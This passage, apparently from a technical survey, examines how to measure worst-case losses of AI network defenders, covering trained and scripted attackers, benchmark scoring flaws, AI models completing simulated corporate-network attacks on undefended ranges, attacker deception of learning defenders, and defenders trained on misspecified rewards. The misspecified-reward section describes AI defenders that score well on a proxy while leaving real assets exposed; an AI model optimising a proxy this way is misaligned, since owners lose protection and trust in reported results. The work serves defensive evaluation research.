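| HMARL4 | −941 | −845 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −324 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 903% |

The step-by-step attacker is a conventional reinforcement learner that chooses one action at a time. It was also trained separately against each defender. The untrained planner is the same 7-billion-parameter model before training. For the untrained planner and GPT-4o, Masukawa and colleagues left out runs in which the generated program crashed. They kept such runs for the trained planner, so the comparison slightly favours the other two.

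Every defender's score against the stock attacker understated its worst case by a wide margin. MARL lost ten times as much to the trained planner as to the stock attacker. The average change across the four defenders was 628%.

That average gives the most weight to the defenders that started out best, because the same added loss is a larger percentage of a smaller initial loss. HMARL4 ended with the worst score in the table but has the smallest percentage change, because it was already losing 941 points to the stock attacker. The total loss across all four defenders rises from 1,447 to 6,892, an increase of 376%.

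Percentages are even harder to interpret in CyberWheel, the second simulator that Masukawa and colleagues used, where the defender's scores can be positive. The trained planner cut the defender's score from 4,575 to 36, a fall of 99%, and the step-by-step attacker cut it to −66, a fall of 101%. The researchers describe the score as a measure of the defender's success with decoys, so a low score may show that the attacker avoided decoys without showing how much damage it did.

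An average over training runs can also hide the worst result, which matters most for a worst-case estimate. In one variant of the experiment, the second language model had no chance to repair faulty code, and H-MARL Expert scored −646, −741 and −1,358 against three attackers trained this way. Masukawa and colleagues treat the last score as an outlier and a sign of unstable training, which is reasonable if the aim is a reliable training method. A tester looking for the worst case should keep the outlier, because it shows that H-MARL Expert can lose at least 1,358 points, not just the 850 in the table.

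In theory, testing against a fixed attacker can rank defenders wrongly, but in this experiment the main error from using the stock attacker was in the size of the losses. The four defenders ranked in the same order, from H-MARL Expert down to HMARL4, against both the stock attacker and the trained planners. Against the step-by-step attacker, the top two swapped places, but they were less than 10 points apart, which is within the spread between runs.

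### Weak attackers, trained and untrained

Training doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. Against HMARL4, the step-by-step attacker did only a third as much damage as the stock scripted attacker, although it had trained for 4 million simulator steps, compared with 1.2 million for the planner. A tester who reported only the step-by-step attacker's result would have understated how much damage HMARL4 could suffer.

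Searches can fail completely. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) ran several attackers against H-MARL Expert for 200 episodes each and counted the episodes in which the attacker compromised at least one machine through its own exploits.

| Attacker | Episodes with a compromise |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% |
| Best of 14 language models alone | 30% |
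| Security-trained language model guiding a reinforcement learner | 94% |
| General language model guiding a reinforcement learner | 100% |

The attacker that used reinforcement learning alone learned to scan the network at nearly every step. Shaikh and colleagues had designed the rewards for the combined system and did not retune them for this attacker, so its failure is due more to their setup than to reinforcement learning in general. But although the defender was the same in every row, a tester who ran only this attacker would have recorded a perfect defence.

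A tester also has to choose the attacker design separately for each simulator. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compares attackers built entirely from reinforcement learning with attackers built entirely from language models, and finds that the better design depends on the simulator. In a CyberWheel network of 1,010 hosts, the reinforcement learners compromised machines but got stuck before gaining full control of them. In CAGE Challenge 4, the language models gained full control but rarely went on to disrupt operations.

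A hand-written attacker can reveal as much about a defender as a trained one. Rice and colleagues changed the stock attacker's probabilities so that it takes full control of machines sooner and spends more of its time disrupting them. They designed this attacker, called Wrecker, without search or a language model. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, about six times the loss in both cases. The trained planner did almost exactly the same damage to H-MARL Expert on average.

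Most changes to a script have much less effect than this. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other hand-written attackers from *Trident*, and it scored from −99 to −206. Seven of the eight did less damage than the stock attacker. Good results against many attackers are therefore weak evidence that a defender is safe if none of those attackers tests its particular weakness.

An attacker can do more damage just by being unfamiliar to the defender. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, studied defenders they had entered in CAGE Challenge 2, which scored entries against two attackers with fixed strategies and one that does nothing. Their best entry came second with a score of −57.14, close to the −54.73 of a comparison defender that had noise-free observations and knew the attacker's strategy in advance. All their defenders did worse against a new attacker, even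 though its strategy was less efficient than those the defenders had trained against.

### What the audit does to rankings

Rice and colleagues first reproduced the published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, compared with −129.53. The scores are therefore repeatable, and the problems are in what people infer from the differences between them.

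KEEP samples its actions from learned probabilities, and the contest's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for the defender. To separate these two sources of randomness, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP several times on the same 100 simulated networks. KEEP's random draws, together with everything that followed from them, accounted for 88.9% of the variance between episodes, and the difficulty of the network accounted for the rest.

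A score averaged over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same policy on the same networks differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could easily be due to chance. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert in the audit's paired runs is too large to be explained by chance.

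Much of that gap, however, comes from the one point that the simulator subtracts for each restoration. KEEP restores about 77 machines per episode, and those penalties make up 41.4% of its loss against the stock attacker. H-MARL Expert restores about 37, and the difference in penalties accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them. Removing the penalty would not necessarily shrink the gap by 40 points, because both defenders might have learned to behave differently without it. But the score already counts the work that users lose during a restoration, and an owner who saw no reason for a further penalty would regard these two defenders as nearly equal.

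The restoration charge also distorts percentage changes. KEEP's loss rises by 496% when Wrecker replaces the stock attacker. If we subtract the restoration charges from both losses, the same network events give an increase of about 850%.

The simulator also discards some actions without an error message. A restoration takes five time steps, and the simulator drops any new order the agent's policy issues during that time. It still deducts a point if the dropped order was a restoration. The observations described in the contest's documentation don't show whether an agent is busy, so a developer who relies on them may not notice the dropped orders.

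KEEP and H-MARL Expert both avoid the penalty with code that checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched these checks off, KEEP's score fell to −286.90 and H-MARL Expert's to −282.41, which reduced the gap between them from 51 points to 4.5. H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions as before at every step of all 100 episodes, so its loss more than doubled only because of penalties for orders that the simulator ignored.

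This can reverse a conclusion about whether an intervention helps. Rice and colleagues added to KEEP a scripted supervisor that orders a restoration whenever it detects a compromised machine. When the supervisor sent orders to busy agents, the combination scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. When it waited until the agents were free, the same actions took place on the network and the score was only 5.5 points worse than KEEP alone, a difference that could be noise.

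Even a well-measured score applies to only one trained policy, and the same training method may produce a much better or worse one. Rice and colleagues fixed some faults in KEEP's training code and trained it from scratch with three random seeds. The three policies scored −190, −219 and −317. The score also depends on how a policy chooses its actions. The released KEEP policy scores −552, almost three times its usual loss, if it always takes its top-rated action instead of sampling from its action probabilities. That figure doesn't measure how exploitable a predictable defender is, because the stock attacker never learns to predict the defender's actions.

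Rice and colleagues then examined the leaderboard and four sets of results published in 2026. None fully reported the policy, the spread of its scores, the scoring rule and the attacker. The three comparisons that ranked defenders used only the stock attacker.

### Ranges with no defender

Tests of AI attackers often have the opposite gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that these ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

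One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI plots steps completed against tokens (units of text) processed by the model, so readers can see whether more computing would have taken the attack further.

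In terms of the payoff table, such a test fills in a single row, in which the defender does nothing. A real defender can always choose to do nothing, so for any attacker $y$,

$$\min_x L(x,y)\;\le\;L(\text{idle},y).$$

An undefended range therefore gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker can be sure of doing against a defender that responds well. It can show that a model has the skills for a long attack, but not whether the model would avoid detection or get back in after a defender removed it.

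### Language models on both sides

A few recent experiments use language models as both attacker and defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model attacker on the same networks with and without a language-model defender. The defender could harden machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

On two test networks, of 6 and 30 hosts, the attacker captured every target when nobody defended and none against the best defence. On a military training scenario, the number of hosts it controlled fell from 16 to zero with a defender. The defender helped less on a business network. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts there when unopposed, and against a defender it took 45% fewer and progressed about three times more slowly.

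These results show how much testing an attack without a defender can overstate its strength, but they don't establish how the defenders would do in the worst case. The attacker could adapt during a run but wasn't trained against these defenders. The defender's complete successes on the two test networks are for the best of three ways of placing it. Runs there also stopped after 60 minutes, so a defence that only delayed the attacker beyond that limit would count as perfect.

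The model alias2-mini shows that results in one role don't carry over to the other. It captured nothing as an attacker on the test networks, so testing defenders against it would reveal very little, but as a defender there it blocked as much as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. On the business network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change compromised credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

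Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran contests between teams that each both attacked and defended. Some teams received advice based on an equilibrium of Cut-The-Rope, the game about attack paths. A team whose attacker and defender shared advice won 52.4% of its matches against a team with no advice and lost 28.6%. In a different exercise, it won 55% and lost 15% against a team whose attacker and defender received separate advice.

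The first result may be partly due to luck. Its percentages match 11 wins and 6 losses in 21 matches. If that was the count, two equally good teams would produce a margin at least that large about one time in three. The two results also don't determine how the team with separate advice would do against the team with none, so ranking all three teams with a single number requires guessing the outcome of that match.

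### When a single rating misleads

Rating systems such as Elo, used in chess, give each player one number and predict a match's result from the difference between the two players' numbers. This fails when results are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three teams have the following win rates.

| Row team's win rate | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% |
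| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Each team wins half its matches on average, so all three get the same rating. The ratings therefore predict even matches, although every match between different teams is lopsided. An owner who chose team A because no team had a higher rating would lose four matches out of five to team C.

Adding near-copies of one team can also move another team into first place. Suppose the pool contains three versions of C that play evenly against each other. B now wins 65% of its matches on average, C wins 50% and A wins 35%. B ranks first because it beats C and there are now more Cs, but A still beats B four times out of five.

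Averages over a set of attackers have the same weakness. Six of the eight extra attackers that Rice and colleagues used against KEEP concentrate on parts of the two deployed networks, so an average over the eight would mostly measure how well KEEP handles that one approach. Adding copies of an attacker doesn't change a worst-case score, because the largest loss stays the same. It doesn't change the equilibrium in the example either. A player who picks A, B or C with equal probability wins half its matches against every team, even if it splits C's third among three versions of C.

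The results in *Trident* show that an attacker's strength depends on its opponent, though they contain no full cycle among the defenders. The stock attacker did three times as much damage to HMARL4 as the step-by-step attacker, but less to each of the other three defenders. A single rating for each attacker cannot express both facts. The four trained planners are harder to compare because *Trident* reports each one's results only against the defender it trained on. Running every planner against all four defenders would produce a proper payoff table.

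### What to report with a measure of exploitability

Measured exploitability depends on the worst attack the tester found, so readers can interpret it only if they know how hard the tester searched. A report should give the number of simulated steps, the number of training runs and the kinds of attacker tried, including those that failed. It should also plot the loss against search effort, as AISI does for its ranges, because a curve that is still rising means the search stopped too early.

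A large search for attackers is not enough by itself to test a defender. The attacker that never compromised H-MARL Expert was trained for at least 20,000 episodes, more than eight times as many as each *Trident* planner had. Two useful checks are to compare every trained attacker with the stock attacker against the same defender, and to plant a known weakness in a defender and see whether the search finds it.

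The report should also state what the attacker could learn about the defender. It may have had the policy's weights, a score after each attempt, or only the log of its own actions. The planners in *Trident* learned from logs and scores, and were penalized if their programs tried to read hidden information in the simulator. One of the scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 knew the whole network from the start. Knowing the policy would not help an attacker against a true minimax defender, but none of these defenders has been shown to be one. A low loss against an attacker with little access is therefore weak evidence that the defender would do well against an attacker with more.

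Finally, the tester should report the variance and measure the winning attack again on fresh episodes, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually too high. If ten attackers were equally strong and each average had a standard error of 6.3 points, the largest measured loss would on average exceed the true one by about 10 points. Against Wrecker, where KEEP's standard error is 32 points, the excess would be about 50. Fresh episodes remove this bias, provided the tester also varies the defender's random seed. An owner who plans to retrain the defender before using it also needs to know the spread between training runs. For KEEP that spread was 127 points, about 20 times the standard error of a single score.

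## When attacker and defender do not want exact opposites

A simulator becomes zero-sum when its designer gives the attacker the defender's score with the sign reversed. Few real intruders aim to minimise the defender's score. Attacks use up their resources, they want particular things from a network, and they gain nothing from much of the disruption a defence causes.

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) scores the attacker and defender separately because their goals are not exact opposites. In this simulator, the attacker receives a reward for every device it controls, which can depend on whether the device contains sensitive data or has crashed, and its actions can carry a penalty. The defender receives the value of the work the devices complete, minus the attacker's rewards from the devices and a penalty for the defender's own actions. The two payoffs need not sum to zero, because the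 attacker gains nothing from the lost work and the defender gains nothing from the attacker's penalties.

Whether an attacker gains from downtime also depends on its purpose. A saboteur gains no matter who causes the downtime, but a spy who needs access for months has a reason to keep the machines running. The simulator's case study is Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign of long, stealthy intrusions into US critical infrastructure.

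One simple defence in that case study, which scans the network every seven days and resets it every 30, left both sides worse off than the equilibrium defence did. Against the attacker from the computed equilibrium, it lowered the attacker's payoff from 1,328 to 840 and the defender's from −15 to −442. In a zero-sum game, no change of defence can lower both payoffs. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of each unit of work, the equilibrium defender scanned less often, because defensive actions delay work.

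### Costs that leave the equilibria alone

Some departures from zero-sum payoffs do no harm. Suppose that monitoring the database in the two-machine network slows it down and costs the owner 0.4, while monitoring the web server is free. Write $G(i,j)$ for the attacker's gain when the defender plays $i$ and the attacker plays $j$, and $c(i)$ for the defender's cost. The owner's loss is then

$$L(i,j)=G(i,j)+c(i).$$

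This game isn't zero-sum, because nobody receives the 0.4 that the defender loses. Giving it to the attacker would make the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. The defender's losses would stay the same. Whatever mixture the defender plays, the attacker's expected gain would rise by the same amount for every target, so its best responses would also stay the same.

In the example, the owner expects to lose $3(1-p)+0.4p$ from an attack on the database and $p+0.4p$ from an attack on the web server. The two are equal at $p=3/4$, as they were without the cost, and the value of the game is 1.05. The defender's mixture stays the same, but the attacker now hits the database with probability 0.35 instead of 0.25, because the defender needs a higher chance of an attack there to justify monitoring it.

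An attacker's costs can be moved in the same way, by subtracting them from the defender's loss. Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, make both moves at once. An operator sends a flow $x$ through a network at a transport cost $T(x)$, and an attacker cuts a set of links $\mu$ at a cost $C(\mu)$. Let $F(x)$ be the amount sent and $F(x^\mu)$ the amount that arrives. The operator values each unit that arrives at $a$, and the attacker values each lost unit at $b$:

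$$u_{\text{op}}=a\,F(x^\mu)-T(x),\qquad u_{\text{att}}=b\,[F(x)-F(x^\mu)]-C(\mu).$$

Divide the first payoff by $a$ and the second by $b$, which changes neither side's preferences. Then add $C(\mu)/b$ to the operator's payoff and $T(x)/a-F(x)$ to the attacker's. Each addition depends only on the other player's move, so it affects nobody's best response. The operator's payoff becomes

$$F(x^\mu)-\frac{T(x)}{a}+\frac{C(\mu)}{b},$$

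and the attacker's becomes exactly the negative of it. Linear programming can then find the equilibria.

The minimax guarantee is less robust than the equilibria. Moving the defender's cost to the attacker leaves the owner's true losses in the table, so the value of the game still limits them. Moving the attacker's cost changes the losses in the table, so the value no longer limits the true ones. Suppose an attack on the database costs the attacker 1 and monitoring is free again. In the converted game, the defender monitors the database with probability 1/2 and the value is 1/2. But the owner's actual average loss in that equilibrium is 3/4, and it would be 3/2 against an attacker who always hit the database despite the cost.

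*Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (Dahan and Amin, 2015), which uses a shorter version of the flow model, also reports that each player has only one strategy with the best worst-case payoff, and that this strategy is not part of any equilibrium when both sides care enough about the flow. In one of the paper's networks, the operator pays 9 to send the full flow. If the attacker values each lost unit at 2, there is an equilibrium in which the operator sends the full flow half the time and averages a payoff of zero. The operator could guarantee zero by sending nothing, whereas this equilibrium strategy would lose 4.5 on average against an attacker who always cut the links.

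### Strategically zero-sum games

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial named the wider class in 1978. A game is strategically zero-sum if it has the same strategic structure as a zero-sum game, even though its payoffs don't add up to zero. Heyman (2019), in *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games*, proves that two kinds of change leave a game's equilibria alone: multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, and adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. Such changes can turn a game into a zero-sum one if there are a positive number $\gamma$ and costs $c(i)$ and $k(j)$ with

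$$L(i,j)=\gamma\,G(i,j)+c(i)+k(j).$$

To check this, take any two defences $i,i'$ and any two attacks $j,j'$. The costs cancel in the combination

$$L(i,j)-L(i,j')-L(i',j)+L(i',j'),$$

so it must equal $\gamma$ times the same combination of the attacker's gains, with one $\gamma$ for the whole table. Heyman cites a method that recognises such games in time proportional to $m^2n$ for a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The result is worth having, since no known algorithm finds an equilibrium of every two-player game in polynomial time. A table of simulated averages will almost never pass an exact test, though, because of sampling error.

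The two-machine network with the spammer, who values the database at 1 and the web server at 3, passes the test. The combination is −4 for both the owner's losses and the attacker's gains, so $\gamma=1$. This agrees with the theorem that links the defender's Nash strategies in single-target security games to those of a zero-sum copy. The equilibrium defence still leaves the owner exposed to a loss of 2.25 from an attack on the database. This is due to the term $k(j)$, since the owner has 2 more at stake than the spammer in an attack on the database and 2 less in an attack on the web server.

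The same example shows that exploitability does not bound an owner's losses. Lanier and colleagues treat their simulator games as general-sum, but they recommend in their introduction deploying the defender's equilibrium strategy because no attacker can exploit it by more than the equilibrium's exploitability. With general-sum payoffs, that figure limits how much more the attacker can gain. The spammer's equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, but the owner could still lose 2.25.

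The guarantee still holds under a stricter condition, that the attacker's gain is always a positive multiple of the owner's loss plus a constant. Rescaling and shifting one side's payoffs then makes the game zero-sum. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) traces the equivalence between these "strictly competitive" games and zero-sum games to a claim Robert Aumann made in 1961. Ilan Adler and co-authors found in 2009 that later writers had often repeated the claim without a formal proof.

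### Restorations that the attacker can provoke

Moving the defender's costs works only if the defender's strategy alone determines them. A defender that resets every machine on the first of the month meets this condition. Most simulated defenders don't, because the number of hosts they restore depends on what they see the attacker do.

Suppose the defender can either restore a machine at every alert or investigate first, and a thief can either break in or only set off false alarms. The table gives the defender's loss, with the thief's gain in brackets.

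| | Break-in | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Restore at every alert | 2 (1) | 4 (0) |
| Investigate first | 3 (3) | 0 (0) |

Restoring at every alert limits the theft to 1 and causes a downtime loss of 1, but false alarms provoke four needless restorations. The thief always prefers to break in. If a designer adds the downtime loss to the thief's gain, false alarms become the best reply to restoring at every alert, because they are worth 4 and a break-in is worth 2. This transfer changes the attacker's behaviour, so it no longer preserves the equilibria.

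Measurements by Rice and colleagues suggest how much this matters in CAGE Challenge 4, where the simulator penalizes the defender for each restoration. The reference defender KEEP restored 77.5 machines per episode against the stock attacker and 74.0 against the more destructive Wrecker. H-MARL Expert restored 37.2 and 40.9, respectively. If restorations depended only on the defender, each defender's two counts would match. Switching to Wrecker changed the restoration penalty by less than four points for each defender, but added more than 700 points to each defender's total loss. The penalty is therefore almost fixed for a given defender across these two attackers.

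But nobody designed either attacker to provoke restorations, and KEEP looks vulnerable to one that does. Only 45.6% of its restorations wiped a machine that the attacker still held, so about 42 per episode wiped machines with no intruder. Some of these were probably responses to false alerts from the simulated users' ordinary work. Five agents taking five steps per restoration could carry out up to 500 restorations in a 500-step episode. If an attacker drove KEEP anywhere near that limit, KEEP would lose more in restoration penalties alone than it loses in total against the stock attacker.

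### Two ways to score the attacker

A designer can train the red agent on the negative of blue's reward or on a separate reward that reflects the attacker's own aims. The first option keeps the game zero-sum, and the worst attack that training finds targets everything the owner's score counts. It also rewards red for provoking needless restorations, which assumes that every intruder wants to sabotage the network.

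In the example with the thief, a defender playing the zero-sum solution responds to each alert by restoring with probability 3/5 and otherwise investigating first, for an expected loss of 2.4 against either attack. A defender trained against the thief's own aims would always restore, because the thief always breaks in. That defender would lose only 2 against the thief, but 4 against a saboteur.

Scoring red on its own aims gives a more realistic opponent, provided the designer knows those aims. But red's best response is then no longer the attack that hurts the owner most, so even a perfectly successful training run can miss the owner's worst case.

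Masukawa and colleagues combined the two approaches. They rewarded their attack planner for milestones such as gaining higher privileges or disrupting a system, and penalised failed exploits and invalid actions, but they reported the damage in blue's score. This mismatch may have led them to understate the worst case. The planner had no direct incentive to cause losses that only blue's score counts, and the penalty for failed exploits may have discouraged noisy attacks that would have provoked restorations.

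A tester with enough computing power could train one attacker to maximize the owner's loss and another to maximize its own gain, then report the owner's loss against each. A large gap would mean that the worst case depends on an attacker who wants to do harm for its own sake, and the owner could then judge whether such an attacker exists.

### What the guarantee still covers

The minimax calculation uses only the owner's losses and covers every attack in the model, whether or not anyone would want to carry it out. Its limit on the owner's loss therefore holds for thieves, spies, saboteurs and attackers who act at random. But the conclusion that a rational attacker will push the loss up to that limit requires opposed payoffs.

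The drawback of the minimax defence is its pessimism. In the two-machine network, an owner who uses it loses 0.75 on average, even against the spammer. With the defence fitted to the spammer, which monitors the database with probability 1/4, the owner loses about 0.25 if the spammer breaks its tie in the owner's favour, but 2.25 if the attacker shares the owner's values of 3 and 1. Compared with the minimax defence, the fitted defence reduces the loss by 0.5 if the owner is right about the attacker and increases it by 1.5 if the owner is wrong.

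### Planning for an uncertain attacker

Defenders rarely know nothing about their attackers, and two kinds of model use partial knowledge. A Bayesian Stackelberg game gives the defender a list of possible attacker types with a probability for each, and the defender commits to the strategy with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the attacker is the spammer with probability $\pi$ and otherwise shares the owner's values. For any $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4, the spammer hits the web server and the other type hits the database, so the expected loss is

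$$\pi p+3(1-\pi)(1-p)=3(1-\pi)+(4\pi-3)\,p.$$

This is linear in $p$, so the best $p$ is at one end of its range. The owner should use the fitted defence when $\pi>3/4$ and the minimax defence when $\pi<3/4$.

| Probability of the spammer | Minimax defence | Fitted defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

An owner who is 70% sure of facing the spammer should therefore still play minimax. One who is 90% sure can save 0.3, but the saving depends on that estimate, and few owners have the data to support it. Finding the best commitment against several attacker types is also NP-hard, as Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006.

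A robust model replaces the probabilities with a range and minimises the largest loss within it. Let $r$ be the highest ratio that the owner considers possible between the attacker's value for the database and its value for the web server. The attacker prefers the web server whenever $p$ is above $r/(1+r)$, so for $r$ up to 3 the owner can hold its loss to just over

$$\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The limit is 0.4 if the attacker values the database at no more than two thirds of the web server's value, and 0.5 if it may value them equally. At $r=3$, the owner's own ratio, the robust defence is the minimax defence, and widening the range beyond that does not change it. The danger is in assuming too narrow a range, since an owner who assumed $r=1$ and met an attacker with a higher ratio would lose about 1.5.

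*Beyond Best Response* (2026) uses quantal response to limit the harm from a wrong model of the attacker. Under quantal response, the attacker is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one.

The defender could also learn the attacker's values by watching what it attacks, but the attacker may respond untruthfully to mislead the defender. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that the defender then normally learns to play its own maximin strategy. This is the minimax defence in the notation used here, and the defender could have computed it without learning the attacker's values.

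If the spammer acts on its true values, the defender learns to monitor the web server three quarters of the time, and the spammer gains 0.75. If it acts as though it valued the database at 3 and the web server at 1, the defender learns to monitor the database three quarters of the time. An attacker who really had those values would then be indifferent between the machines, so the spammer can attack the web server every time without revealing its true values. It gains 2.25, three times as much as before, and the owner loses 0.75. Pretending to value the database even more would reduce the spammer's gain, because it would have to attack the database to maintain the pretence.

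*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly so, for several ways the leader might learn. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) finds that a defender who ignores such deception can lose a great deal.

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender account for the attacker's lies by committing in advance to a policy, which specifies the strategy it will play after each thing it might learn. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy, and a heuristic for cases where the attacker's possible payoffs are infinite in number or completely unknown. In their experiments, both did significantly better than a defender that treated the attacker's responses as truthful.

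## When the AI defender's objective is only partly specified

An owner who uses an AI system to defend a network has to tell it what to protect. For a reinforcement learner, that instruction is a reward function, which rarely covers everything the owner could lose. The game then has three parties: the owner, who bears the losses; the AI defender, which minimises the losses written into its reward (its proxy objective); and the attacker, who exploits the real network.

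As before, $L(x,y)$ is the owner's expected loss, and $P(x,y)$ is the loss according to the proxy. A defender that solves the game using the proxy loss plays a mixed strategy $\hat x$ that minimises $\max_y P(x,y)$. The developer sees the worst-case proxy loss, $\max_y P(\hat x,y)$. The minimax theorem limits this loss but not the owner's worst-case loss, $\max_y L(\hat x,y)$.

### Wrong weights and missing machines

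In the two-machine network, the database is worth 3 to the owner and the web server is worth 1. A defender that can monitor one machine can limit the owner's expected loss to 0.75. The table shows what happens when the defender solves the game with other values.

| Proxy values (database, web server) | Probability of monitoring the database | Worst case by the proxy | Owner's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
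| 3, 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300, 100 | 3/4 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 6, 1 | 6/7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only the ratio of the two values affects the defender's choice, so a proxy that multiplies both by 100 does not increase the owner's losses. A proxy that assigns the machines equal value doubles the owner's worst-case loss, yet the developer measures a loss of only 0.5, which looks better than anything a correct defender could achieve. If the reward leaves out the database, the defence looks perfect to the developer, but an attacker who targets the database takes 3 every time.

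Undervaluing a machine is more dangerous than overvaluing it. If the proxy values the database at $\rho$ times the web server, the owner's worst case is

$$\max\left\{\frac{3}{1+\rho},\ \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\right\}.$$

This rises towards 3 as $\rho$ falls to zero, but it never exceeds 1 when $\rho$ is too large.

More training on a bad proxy can also make the defence worse. Suppose the reward omits the database, and the defender starts training with a 1/2 probability of monitoring it. As that probability falls to zero, the worst-case loss measured by the proxy falls from 0.5 to 0, while the owner's worst-case loss rises from 1.5 to 3. Hicks and colleagues use the term reward hacking for agents that maximise reward without producing a valid defence, and they cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target. The defender in this example, however, correctly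 solves the stated problem without exploiting a bug.

A defender with an imperfect objective may still be the best one available. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment, but that a misaligned agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with less reach. Suppose a human team knows the right values but is on duty for only half the hours, chosen at random. Its best plan is to watch the database whenever it is on duty, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 1.5. An AI defender that is always on duty has a worst-case expected loss of 1, even if it values the database at only twice the web server.

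### How the error reaches the owner

The double oracle bound on payoff errors applies here, with the proxy as the estimated table. If every entry is within $t$ of the owner's true loss, the owner's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most $2t$. Lanier and colleagues note in a footnote that the bound holds whatever causes the errors, including a misspecified model, but they study only sampling and prediction errors.

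The proxy needs rescaling before anyone applies the bound. A proxy that assigns the machines values of 300 and 100 has a raw error of 297, but dividing by 100 removes it. A proxy that assigns them equal values fits best when rescaled to 2 and 2, which leaves an error of 1 on each machine. The bound then allows an excess of 2, while the actual excess is 0.75.

Their sharper bound weights each error by how often the opponent plays the corresponding strategy, but a target that nobody attacks can still matter, as the omitted database shows. Because the database is worth nothing in the proxy game, that game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always hits the web server and the defender always monitors it. The only wrong entry is the attack on an unmonitored database, which is 0 in the proxy game instead of 3.

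This error has zero weight under the attacker's mixture, and the defender can't improve its play against an attacker who only hits the web server. But the defender's mixture gives the error full weight, because the defender never monitors the database. The attacker can therefore gain at most 3, which is exactly what it gains by switching to the database.

A red agent trained on the negated proxy will find this attack only by accident, because hitting the database earns it no reward. Double oracle would stop with a measured exploitability of zero, and more computing power would not help.

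### When a wrong objective helps its owner

In a zero-sum game, no error in the defender's objective can help an owner whose attacker best-responds. Whatever the objective is, it leads the defender to some mixture $\hat x$, and

$$\max_y L(\hat x,y)\;\ge\;\min_x\max_y L(x,y)=v.$$

The right-hand side is the smallest worst case that any mixture can achieve. Hiding the defender's choice doesn't help either, because an attacker who plays its own minimax mixture gains at least $v$ against every defence.

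Testing against a fixed attacker can hide this damage. If the attacker is a script that always hits the web server, the defender that ignores the database loses nothing and would rank above the minimax defender.

The harm also depends on which attacker the defender trains against. Suppose the defender uses the equal-value proxy, but the red agent's reward is the owner's true loss. At equilibrium the defender has to leave the red agent indifferent between the machines, so it monitors the database with probability 3/4, as the owner would want. This is an instance of Korzhyk and colleagues' result that in single-target security games, the attacker's values determine the defender's equilibrium strategy. But their result requires that the defender gain something by covering each target, and it gains nothing by covering a database that its proxy omits. In that case the red agent always attacks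 the database, the defender's proxy loss is zero whatever it monitors, and every probability of monitoring the database from 0 to 3/4 is part of an equilibrium. Training against a red agent rewarded with the true loss can therefore correct wrong weights in the proxy without correcting an omission.

If the payoffs are not exactly opposed, a wrong objective can help the owner by working as a commitment. Suppose a ransomware attack costs the attacker 1 to mount and the ransom is 2. The owner loses 2 by paying and 3 by restoring from backups. Once attacked, the owner prefers to pay, so the attack is profitable and the owner loses 2. An AI defender whose reward counts a ransom as a loss of 5 would always restore. An attacker who knows this doesn't attack, and the owner loses nothing. In a zero-sum version, where the attacker gains whatever the owner loses, the attacker would still attack this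 defender and the owner would lose 3.

Economists have studied this effect as strategic delegation. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed competing firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. Owners reward extra production by more than the profit it brings when the firms compete on quantity, and by less when they compete on price with differentiated goods.

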